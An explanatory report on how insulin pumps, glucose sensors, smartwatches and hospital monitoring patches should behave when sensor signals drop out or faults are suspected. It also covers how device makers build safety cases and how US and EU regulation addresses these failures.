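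The alert should tell the wearer what has failed, because the remedies differ. Insulet advises Dexcom users to check whether the Dexcom display still has readings. If it does, the fault may be temporary, or the pump and sensor may be badly placed. They should be at least 3 inches apart and within line of sight of each other on the body. Moving the pump won't help if the sensor has expired. A message such as "Pump can't reach sensor. Sensor is working" would save a wearer woken at night from having to diagnose the fault.

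A sleeping child or a very ill adult may need someone else to respond. Most of these systems let a relative follow the readings on another phone, but ADCES lists no remote sharing for Tandem pumps used with a Libre 3 Plus sensor. The relative's screen must show "glucose steady" differently from "no data since 02:00". Alerts can fail to reach the relative's phone, so designers should not count it as a second alarm unless the system can confirm that the message was delivered.

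Some warnings can help when a faulty sensor is still sending data. The Omnipod 5 sounds a "check blood glucose" alarm when it has paused insulin, or delivered the maximum, for too long. A sensor stuck at a false high value would keep the pump at its maximum, so the alarm can reveal an error that no missing-data rule would detect. The alarm is triggered by the pattern of insulin delivery, not by a direct check of the sensor, and it may take hours to sound. But it prompts the user to take a finger-prick reading, which doesn't depend on the faulty sensor and which the controller can't obtain by itself.

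For earlier versions of Omnipod 5, the guide Insulet supported told users to clear the alarm, spend at least five minutes in manual mode and then switch automation back on. Close Concerns' *Insulet launches enhanced Omnipod 5 algorithm with 100 mg/dL target* (2026) reports that users with prolonged high glucose now only have to check it, and stay in automated mode. ADCES still lists a period in limited mode after a prolonged pause in insulin, lasting until the user clears the alarm. Without the forced exit, users can't forget to turn automation back on, but they can more easily tap "OK" without testing. Close Concerns asked how many exits the change would prevent, but there is no public figure yet.

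### When stopping causes the harm

Switching off makes a heating pad safe but can endanger someone using an insulin pump, even though engineers often think of "off" as the safe state. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin of their own, and pumps use only fast-acting insulin, so when a pump stops, there is no slow-acting insulin under the skin to keep working. Glucose can become dangerously high within hours.

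The November 2026 recall of certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps shows how serious a mistaken stop can be. According to the FDA's notice, as relayed by Newsroom America, the pumps sounded alarms for blockages in the flow of insulin (occlusions) when there were none, and suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and resumed treatment. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem. Better sensor coverage would not have helped, because the pumps stopped after wrongly detecting a blockage, not after losing the glucose signal.

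The injuries are relevant to sensor gaps because the same choice arises whenever a device detects a possible fault. If a blockage is real, the insulin isn't reaching the wearer anyway, so suspending delivery does little further harm and most of the benefit comes from the alarm. After a false alarm, though, the suspension itself causes the harm. Continuing delivery isn't safe either, since pressure can build behind a real blockage and release a large dose when it clears. A pump might pause, test the line again and resume basal insulin if the line is clear, but engineers would have to show that the second test doesn't repeat the error of the first.

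Tandem removed the affected pumps and sent new instructions to users of all other Mobi pumps. According to the notice, responding promptly to alarms reduces the risk. Safety therefore again depends on someone waking up to an alarm, even though people with alarm fatigue may not respond.

An earlier Mobi fault involved an even less essential part, the motor that makes the pump vibrate for alerts. According to FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025), the pump checks the current through this motor, and some software versions wrongly detected that it was out of range. The pump then stopped delivering insulin and disconnected from both the glucose sensor and the phone app. Tandem had reported four serious injuries and no deaths by 4 November 2025.

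A pump that can't alert its user is a hazard, so the check had a purpose. But this pump could still make a sound, and it had a phone app. It could have kept basal insulin running while using the sound and the app to report the suspected fault and prompt the user to arrange a replacement. This graceful degradation would have been possible because the suspect part had no role in delivering insulin.

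Certain Tandem t:slim X2 pumps also had an alarm hardware problem. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* describes a speaker fault that can lead to a malfunction and stop insulin delivery. Tandem planned a software update to detect a failing speaker sooner and add persistent vibration alerts. In the meantime, users had to rely on phone apps as a second source of alarms.

A team can compare the two errors directly. Let p be the probability that a suspected fault is real. Stopping does less harm on average when

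p × harm of continuing with a real fault > (1 − p) × harm of stopping for a false one

If continuing with a real fault is three times as harmful as a needless stop, stopping is better only when p is above 25%. The harm of stopping also grows with time, so a five-minute pause may be right when an indefinite one is not. For a missing glucose signal, the equation usually favours a modest basal dose over no insulin, but it favours a pause if the last readings were low or falling fast.

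### Starting again without acting on old data

Restarting can be hard even after the data return, because a controller that predicts future glucose needs recent readings to determine whether glucose is rising or falling, and those readings are missing.

FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) reports that version 7.9 of Tandem's 2025 software calculated glucose trends incorrectly across a sensor gap if the value at either end was above 255 mg/dL. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin. The recall notice lists only 85 Mobi pumps, but the defect also affected the t:slim X2. Tandem told users to switch off the automation immediately and continue with their programmed rates. This fallback mode was the safe way to run the pump until a correction arrived.

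Even correct software can infer a false trend from the first readings after a gap. Suppose two readings arrive five minutes apart and each can be wrong by 10 mg/dL in either direction. Their difference can then be off by up to 20 mg/dL, and the slope by up to 4 mg/dL per minute. Tandem's controller predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, and over that time a straight-line forecast with this slope error could be off by as much as 120 mg/dL. A third reading five minutes later halves the possible error if the slope is calculated between the first and last readings.

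According to the FDA summary for the Omnipod 5, full automation resumes when the pump receives a valid glucose value. Requiring more readings before every change would delay useful treatment, so a designer could require them only before giving extra insulin. One believable low reading is enough reason to reduce insulin. For an increase, the controller could wait for three consistent readings, which would add about 10 minutes at the basal rate.

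Sensors that store readings may also send an hour of old values within seconds when the link returns. These values belong in the record, but the controller should check when the sensor measured each one and never dose on an old value as though it were current. The delayed readings on some iPhones running Dexcom's G7 app show that software does get this wrong.

The controller may also have no record of what the wearer did during the gap. Someone whose iLet stopped after 72 hours would probably inject insulin, perhaps a type that lasts all day. If the pump restarts as soon as a new sensor connects, without a record of that injection, it can deliver basal insulin on top of the injected dose. After a long stop, the device should therefore prompt the user to report any injected insulin and dose cautiously until they answer.

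The 780G is stricter and requires a finger-prick reading before it leaves manual mode, which gives an independent check on the new sensor data. However, someone who is busy or has left their meter at home may go without automation for the rest of the day. A required check makes most sense when the device stopped because the sensor seemed inaccurate. After a simple radio dropout, the returning readings are as trustworthy as the earlier ones.

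### Watches that can't tell

A watch that screens for an illness controls no treatment, so its fallback mostly needs to be worded honestly. When someone takes an on-demand ECG and the signal is poor, the app can show "inconclusive". This is a minor inconvenience, because the wearer is present and can sit still and try again. The app must display this result differently from a normal one and should never save the two under the same label.

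Repeating the recording won't help if an unusual heart rhythm caused the inconclusive result. After several inconclusive results in a row, the app could suggest showing the recordings to a doctor. Anyone with chest pain or faintness needs help whatever the screen shows, and the inconclusive message is a good place to say so.

Missing data is harder to handle in background features, because the wearer never asked for a result and won't notice that one is missing. A hypertension feature that averages 30 days of data could report its coverage, for example "Enough data on 12 of the last 30 days". Otherwise, a person who rarely wore the watch can't tell whether they got no notification because their readings were normal or because there were too few of them. Hypertension develops over years, so a line in the monthly summary is enough, and it doesn't need to interrupt the wearer.

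Failing to tell the wearer about a gap in monitoring is more serious for a feature that calls an ambulance when the pulse stops, so the watch should show plainly when it isn't monitoring. It should also warn the wearer before the battery dies. For example, software can estimate in the evening that the battery will last only until 03:00 and suggest charging the watch before bed. The watch can't warn its wearer once it is off the wrist and in another room, so people who live alone should not treat it as their only protection.

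### Back to manual checks on the ward

When a patch fails on a hospital ward, a nurse usually takes the readings instead, using a thermometer, a blood pressure cuff and a finger probe. The display should replace the last number with a message such as "Not monitoring since 02:00", and the system should alert a named member of staff. A ward can't assume that the patch will send this alert, because approval for continuous monitoring doesn't always cover alarms.

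Returning to the routine schedule may be much too slow. If nurses check vital signs every eight hours and the patch fails just after a check, the patient could go almost eight hours without a measurement. The ward needs a separate schedule for patients whose patch has failed, starting with a full set of manual readings when the warning arrives. Staff can then choose the interval between checks based on how ill the patient is and how quickly they could get worse.

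Manual checks during sensor gaps take staff time. Suppose a ward has 30 patients with oxygen probes that work 72% of the time, as the probe did for the median patient in COSMIC-19. On average, 30 × 0.28 = 8.4 patients have no oxygen reading at any moment. If each needed a five-minute check every hour, the ward would need 42 minutes of nursing time per hour. The burden would be lower if most gaps ended within minutes. A hospital can estimate it from its own gap lengths before it buys the system, and if it can't spare the staff, the checks won't get done.

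A failure that affects every patient at once is worse. If the Wi-Fi goes down, the same hourly checks for all 30 patients take 150 minutes of nursing time per hour, which would occupy two and a half nurses full time. The plan for an outage has to rank patients by risk in advance, and staff need a copy that doesn't depend on the network.

When only one vital sign is missing, the display can show the range of scores the patient could have. If the other signs give a patient three NEWS2 points, a missing oxygen reading could add up to three more, so the full score is between 3 and 6. An alert threshold of 5 falls within that range, so the screen should show "3 to 6, oxygen missing" and prompt a nurse to measure oxygen now.

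## Making and judging the safety case

Someone has to decide whether these precautions make the product safe enough to release. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft have written safety cases for decades.

A safety case has five parts. The claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the device warns a nurse within 20 minutes of losing the signal". The context is who will use the device, where, and under what assumptions. The evidence is test results, studies and field records, and the argument is the reasoning from that evidence to the claim. The remaining doubt is what the evidence doesn't settle, with a reason for accepting it.

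Teams easily skip the argument because the link between test and claim seems obvious to them. A test on 100 volunteers sitting still is good evidence for those conditions. In the argument, the team has to explain why the result also holds for a confused patient pulling at the strap at night. If nobody can explain that, the team needs another test.

### A wristband that warns of low oxygen

A hypothetical wristband for adults on general surgical wards measures oxygen saturation every minute and alerts a nurse when the value stays at or below 88% for ten minutes. Nurses also continue their routine checks. As in the earlier alarm example, an undetected fall in oxygen could cause serious harm within 30 minutes, and a nurse needs ten minutes to arrive and act. The main claim of the safety case is that the wristband is acceptably safe for this use when its signal drops out. Four smaller claims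 support it.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The device detects gaps | Staged failures of each kind, and ward recordings with a second oximeter | It accepts a frozen or noisy signal as a reading |
| Its decisions during gaps stay within stated limits | Replayed recordings with gaps before, at and after the start of low oxygen | A warning comes too late, or an old value appears as current |
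| Nurses know when monitoring has stopped | A simulated night shift, then response times from real wards | Nurses believe that an unmonitored patient is being monitored |
| Field data would reveal a wrong assumption | A written plan with a sample size, a trigger and a named person who must act | The worst gaps never reach the maker's records |

For the first claim, the team might set a target of detecting at least 95% of gaps longer than two minutes. If the device detects all of 59 staged gaps, the team can claim to have met this target with 95% confidence. Each kind of failure needs its own 59 tests, so testing five kinds (a removed band, a flat battery, a lost radio link, a frozen value and noise) takes 295. A wristband with a flat battery can't send an alert, so the ward's receiving station has to detect the missing signal. Real failures are also messier than staged ones, so the team also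 needs ward recordings, including some from patients with dark skin and cold hands.

The second claim needs limits that a tester can check. The device must never show an old value as current or count a gap as normal oxygen, and it must warn a nurse within 20 minutes of the last valid reading. But a device can meet all these limits and still fail to get a nurse there in time. Suppose oxygen falls to 86% and stays there for nine minutes, and then the signal stops. If the software pauses its ten-minute low-oxygen timer during the gap, the alert doesn't sound. The gap warning comes 20 minutes after the last reading, which is 29 minutes after the fall began. The nurse acts at 39 minutes, nine minutes too late.

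Pausing the timer is fine for gaps of a minute or two, but here the team needs to require that a low-oxygen timer already running keep running through the gap. The alert then sounds at 10 minutes and the nurse acts at 20. The test protocol for models with missing sensors would expose a timer that wrongly pauses, because it places some gaps partway through an event.

The third claim depends on people. According to the FDA's review of the Omnipod 5 insulin controller, its maker ran seven rounds of usability studies before clearance and then tested the final design on 64 representative users in a simulated setting. A similar study of the wristband could show whether nurses understand the message "Not monitoring". It would be weaker evidence of how fast they would respond in real use, because people in a simulation know something is going to happen.

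The number of warnings also matters. On a ward with 30 patients, three gap warnings per patient in an eight-hour shift add up to 90, or about one every five minutes, and nurses would soon start ignoring them. The team should therefore set a maximum number of warnings per shift as part of the third claim, and treat exceeding it as a defeat even if every warning is correct.

Three good results can still add up to a mediocre one. If the device detects 95% of long gaps, warns on time in 99% of those, and a nurse responds within ten minutes to 90% of the warnings, then

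0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90 = 85%

of the low-oxygen events that begin in a long gap get a timely response. If 20% of all events begin in such gaps, about 3% of all events get no timely response because of dropout. The safety case should state that figure and explain why it is acceptable, perhaps because routine checks would miss far more without the wristband.

That 20% is an assumption, and the fourth claim is that field data would show if it were wrong. To test it, some patients could wear a second oximeter until the team has recorded 50 low-oxygen events. If 16 or more began in a gap, the maker would have to act. This would happen by chance about 3% of the time if the true rate were 20%, and about 90% of the time if it were 40%. At a true rate of 25%, it would happen only about one time in six, so the test would probably miss a small error in the assumption. If one patient-night in 20 includes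 an event, recording 50 events would take about 1,000 patient-nights.

The remaining uncertainties in this case include whether there are rare kinds of failure that no test triggered, and whether wards will keep up routine checks once the wristbands arrive. A named person with the authority to delay the release should sign to accept responsibility for these uncertainties.

### US rules that name the hazard

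US law already treats signal loss in glucose sensors as a hazard in its own right. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) added 21 CFR 862.1355, a regulation for continuous glucose monitors that send readings to other devices, such as insulin pumps. The risks it lists include users being unable to make treatment decisions because signal dropout or lost communication leaves them without glucose values. The maker must show that, throughout its claimed life, the sensor does not allow "clinically significant gaps" that would prevent connected devices from achieving their intended use. The labelling must also describe how often gaps occurred in the clinical study and how long they lasted, separately for each intended user group and insertion site.

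The regulation is much more exact about accuracy. In adults, for example, the study has to show with 95% confidence that more than 87% of readings fall within 20% of a laboratory blood value. It sets no such number for gaps, and missing readings don't lower the accuracy figures because there is nothing to compare with the blood sample. Some flexibility makes sense, since different connected devices can tolerate different gaps. But the maker and the FDA then have to settle the limit for each product, and a patient or doctor sees only the figures in the labelling. Those figures may be better than most users will get, because people in a study probably look after their sensors more carefully.

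FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) added a companion regulation, 21 CFR 862.1356, for software that calculates insulin doses and sends them to a pump. The software's maker must show that therapy stays safe when communication is interrupted, lost or re-established. Tests must show that the system correctly handles and logs critical events, such as a command or a pump blockage, that occur during the interruption. The controller must also record when connections fail and return, which investigators need to know if someone is hurt.

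Parts of this regulation come close to requiring a safety case. The maker has to trace every hazard to a control and show that every control works in the final design. It must also agree with the makers of connected devices on who investigates complaints and reports injuries. Without such an agreement, the sensor and pump companies could each blame the other's device.

Compliance doesn't guarantee that later versions will be safe. Tandem's Control-IQ was the first controller under this regulation, but in 2025 newer Tandem software miscalculated glucose trends across sensor gaps. A safety case therefore applies to one software version, and the maker has to repeat the relevant tests after every update.

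The Omnipod 5 review shows how a regulator can state remaining doubt openly. FDA reviewers found the design features for interrupted communication adequate, but wrote that there was "uncertainty remaining" about the balance of risks and benefits in a broader population. The clinical study was too small to compare rates of severe low glucose and ketoacidosis, so the agency planned to order another study after release. The 13-week study amounted to only about 60 person-years. Even if no cases of a given injury occur in a study of that size, the true rate could still be as high as about 5 per 100 person-years. The review also reports that participants spent about 95% of their time in automated mode, but gives no separate figure for limited mode, which matters most when the sensor drops out.

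Neither regulation covers watches, rings or hospital patches, although their makers could adopt the same requirements voluntarily. Two international standards apply to medical devices more widely. ISO 14971, on risk management, requires the maker to identify signal loss as a hazard if it could lead to harm, estimate and control the risk, judge the remaining risk, and keep checking those judgements after release. IEC 60601-1-8, on alarms in medical electrical equipment, requires the maker to prioritise each alarm by how serious the harm could be and how soon it could happen, including technical alarms such as those for a lost signal.

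### When the same sensor is a wellness product

The oxygen wristband is a medical device because it alerts nurses to a clinical problem. A product with the same optical sensor can avoid nearly all of these duties if its maker sells it for another purpose. For example, FDA's general wellness guidance of January 2026 treats a portable product that monitors pulse rate or oxygen saturation during exercise and hiking as a low-risk wellness product. By contrast, RingConn (2026) announced in October that FDA had cleared its smart ring to measure blood oxygen, which means the agency found it substantially equivalent to devices already on the market.

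A wearable that estimates blood pressure, oxygen or heart rate variability can qualify as a wellness product if it doesn't pierce the skin, claim to replace an authorised device, or guide clinical action. If it shows values that look like clinical ones, the maker has to validate them. In a town hall about the guidance, FDA staff said there are no specific requirements for this validation. A maker can do its own testing and need not publish it, though the agency encourages publication and may ask for a summary. The guidance doesn't require makers to assess how the product behaves when the signal is lost. A maker could validate its oxygen readings on people sitting still and never measure how often a sleeping wearer gets no reading.

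The guidance also removes a source of evidence about harm, because the FDA does not intend to check whether low-risk wellness products meet medical device requirements, including the duty to report serious injuries and malfunctions. The fourth claim in the wristband's safety case would therefore depend entirely on what the company chose to collect. According to the guidance, a product's inclusion in it doesn't establish that anyone has shown the product to be safe or effective.

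According to the town hall, when a wellness product suggests seeing a professional, the notification should not use colours or sounds that mark the value as abnormal. The limits on health notifications are no reason to leave out a message such as "No oxygen readings since 02:00", because it describes the device and not the wearer's body.

The boundary between wellness and medicine can also move quickly. In July 2025, the FDA sent a warning letter to the wearable company WHOOP about a feature that estimates blood pressure. Mintz's *FDA Warning Letter Reminds Industry that Wellness Claims Only Go So Far* (2025) reports that the agency called this "not a low-risk function" because errors could have serious consequences. In its January 2026 guidance, the agency accepted blood pressure estimates for wellness use, which MedTech Dive describes as a change of stance. In June, FDA's *Closeout Letter*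 (2026) confirmed that the agency would not enforce the device requirements for the modified version of WHOOP's feature.

WHOOP had changed the feature and its labelling, so the agency was not judging the same product. But a wrong blood pressure estimate could mislead someone just as easily in 2026 as it could in 2025. A team that bases its safety case on how the product could hurt someone won't have to start again when the category changes.

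### What applies in Europe, and when

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires makers to reduce the risks from a single fault in a device's software or electronics. Devices that monitor clinical parameters must have suitable alarms for situations that could lead to death or a severe decline in health. Makers must also collect and analyse data on their products after release. For the oxygen wristband, these requirements would cover a sensor that fails during the night. As in the US, software for lifestyle and well-being purposes falls outside the rules.

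Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. AI in a medical device is generally high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale, which would be the case for the wristband.

This duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because technical standards were late. According to the law firm CMS, the duty will apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. A wristband on sale in Europe today has to meet the device rules but not Article 15.

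The amending regulation also narrows the meaning of "safety component", one of the terms used to decide which AI systems are high-risk. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Functions that serve only convenience or performance optimisation don't count. This could matter for software that checks signal quality inside a larger product, since one maker might describe it as a safeguard and another as a way to get smoother charts. Regardless of the maker's description, a reviewer should look at what happens when the software fails.

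The duty may also change before it takes effect. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed exempting AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements while keeping the power to set specific rules later, according to Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The July amendment did not include this exemption, and Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify medical devices in the EU, confirms that the Act's requirements still apply directly to these devices. But the amendment lets the Commission limit duties where product law already gives equal protection, and Taylor Wessing (2026) expects the overlap to be resolved mainly through the reform of the device rules.

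On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements for AI medical devices and asked the Commission to propose tailored rules, as Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports. The committee's position is not yet law. A company planning a 2028 launch can't be sure which law will contain the robustness duty, but would be unwise to assume the duty will disappear. The company would need much the same tests under either law.

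### How strictly to regulate consumer products

People who favour light rules argue that these products pose little risk and benefit many people. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Eases Wellness Device Regulation, But Marketing Is Still Key* (2026) describes the FDA's aims as faster innovation and more predictability for developers. Jorge Nieva, a physician quoted in Pratt's *FDA signals softer stance on health devices* (2026), sees no need for the federal government to regulate fitness trackers or apps that help people relax or sleep better. Thomas Kingsley, also a physician, thinks the guidance mostly formalises how the agency already treated these products. Clinical trials cost money, so a tracker that had to pass one would probably reach fewer people, and it's hard to see what harm a trial of a sleep score would prevent.

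John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, replies that consumers don't distinguish wellness products from medical devices the way regulators do. In a JAMA essay, summarised by Henry in *It’s time to rethink how wellness apps, devices are regulated*, he argues that a continuous stream of body data can create "an impression of clinical precision" and lead to needless anxiety or false reassurance. He compares wellness products to dietary supplements, whose disclaimers may not stop buyers from assuming someone has tested them. He suggests that the FDA consider what a product does in practice as well as what its maker claims, ask for more evidence for products that give individual health insights, and monitor widely used products more closely. He does not want every wellness product regulated like a medical device.

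The dispute depends on how many people use a wellness product as a monitor, and little direct evidence exists on that. The studies of reassurance that Dong and Yang reviewed involved hospital patients, who may behave differently from people who buy a watch for running. But even a small share could matter. If a product had a million users and one in a thousand relied on its oxygen reading when deciding whether to call a doctor, that would be 1,000 people. Any harm among them would be hard to detect because injury reports aren't mandatory.

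For dropout, a narrower rule seems better than either position. It could require any product that shows a vital sign to display when the sign was last measured, and require the maker to publish how often typical users have no reading. This would need no clinical trial, since the company's servers often already hold the data. The rule wouldn't correct a wrong reading, but it would stop a hiker with altitude sickness from being reassured by an oxygen reading taken two hours earlier.

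### When the conclusion comes first

A safety case starts from the conclusion that the product is safe and then collects support for it. If the company has already announced a launch date, the document can become an argument for a decision that nobody intends to revisit. Even an honest team can make a poor device look good through a combination of defensible choices, such as counting a 75-minute sensor failure as time when the patient wasn't wearing the device, leaving out patients who took it off early, and reporting the average instead of the result for the worst group.

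In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed key dangers. Many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, so writing the case became a paperwork exercise. A wearable company with millions of satisfied users could easily make the same assumption about its product.

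Independent review is the usual remedy. A reviewer with no stake in the launch may notice, for instance, that the oxygen wristband's timer pauses during a gap. But reviewers often depend on the maker for their fee and their information. The Nimrod project also had an independent adviser, who according to Haddon-Cave failed to check the work properly. A review is more useful if the reviewer can see the raw data, choose some of the tests and publish objections that the maker rejected.

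Before it runs any tests, the team can also write down the findings that would defeat each claim. If the team states in advance that one warning later than 20 minutes defeats the second claim, a 26-minute warning is harder to dismiss as an outlier. People still find ways to explain away bad results, and they can set limits so loose that nothing would exceed them. The list also contains only failures that somebody thought of. To find more, the team can give the same evidence to a second team and ask it to argue that the device is unsafe.

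Monitoring after release can catch problems that were missed earlier, but by then users are already at risk. When Abbott recalled its faulty glucose sensors, about half of them had already been used or had expired. Dropout makes monitoring harder, because a device that loses its connection may also lose the record of what went wrong. The wristband should therefore store its log of gaps and send it when the connection returns, and the maker should treat a device that never reconnects as a possible failure.

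Regulators may come to rely more on such monitoring. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that an FDA discussion paper of August 2026 considers accepting more uncertainty before the release of medical devices that use generative AI, in return for more monitoring afterwards. That trade is reasonable only if the monitoring can detect the relevant harm and someone is obliged to act on it. The oxygen wristband would therefore need a trigger such as 16 events in 50, an agreed response such as stopping new sales, and a person outside the sales department who can order that response.

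### Questions for the maker

A hospital buyer or reviewer rarely has time to check a whole safety case. These questions should reveal most of the weak ones:

1. For what share of the intended monitoring time did patients on wards like ours have a usable reading? Ask for the figure for the worst-served tenth of patients and for the longest gaps, and check that it includes people who took the device off early.
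2. How many of the events in your tests began during a gap, and how do you know? A maker that used only its own device to find events can't answer this.
3. What happens if I take it off now? Remove the device during the demonstration and time the warning. Then strap it to a rolled-up towel and see whether it reports a value.
4. What does the alert timer do when the signal stops while the patient's oxygen is already low?
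5. How many technical warnings will each nurse receive per shift, and on which ward did you measure that?
6. Which software version did you test, and what has changed since?
7. Which results would have stopped the release, and when did you write them down? If the maker set the limits after the tests, give the results less weight.
8. Who reviewed the safety case, who paid them, and what did they object to? A review with no objections probably wasn't thorough.
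9. What are you assuming that our staff will do? The case may depend on routine checks, spare devices or a nurse who can arrive within ten minutes at night, and only the hospital knows whether it can provide them.
10. What data will you collect from our patients, what finding would make you warn us, and how soon would we hear?
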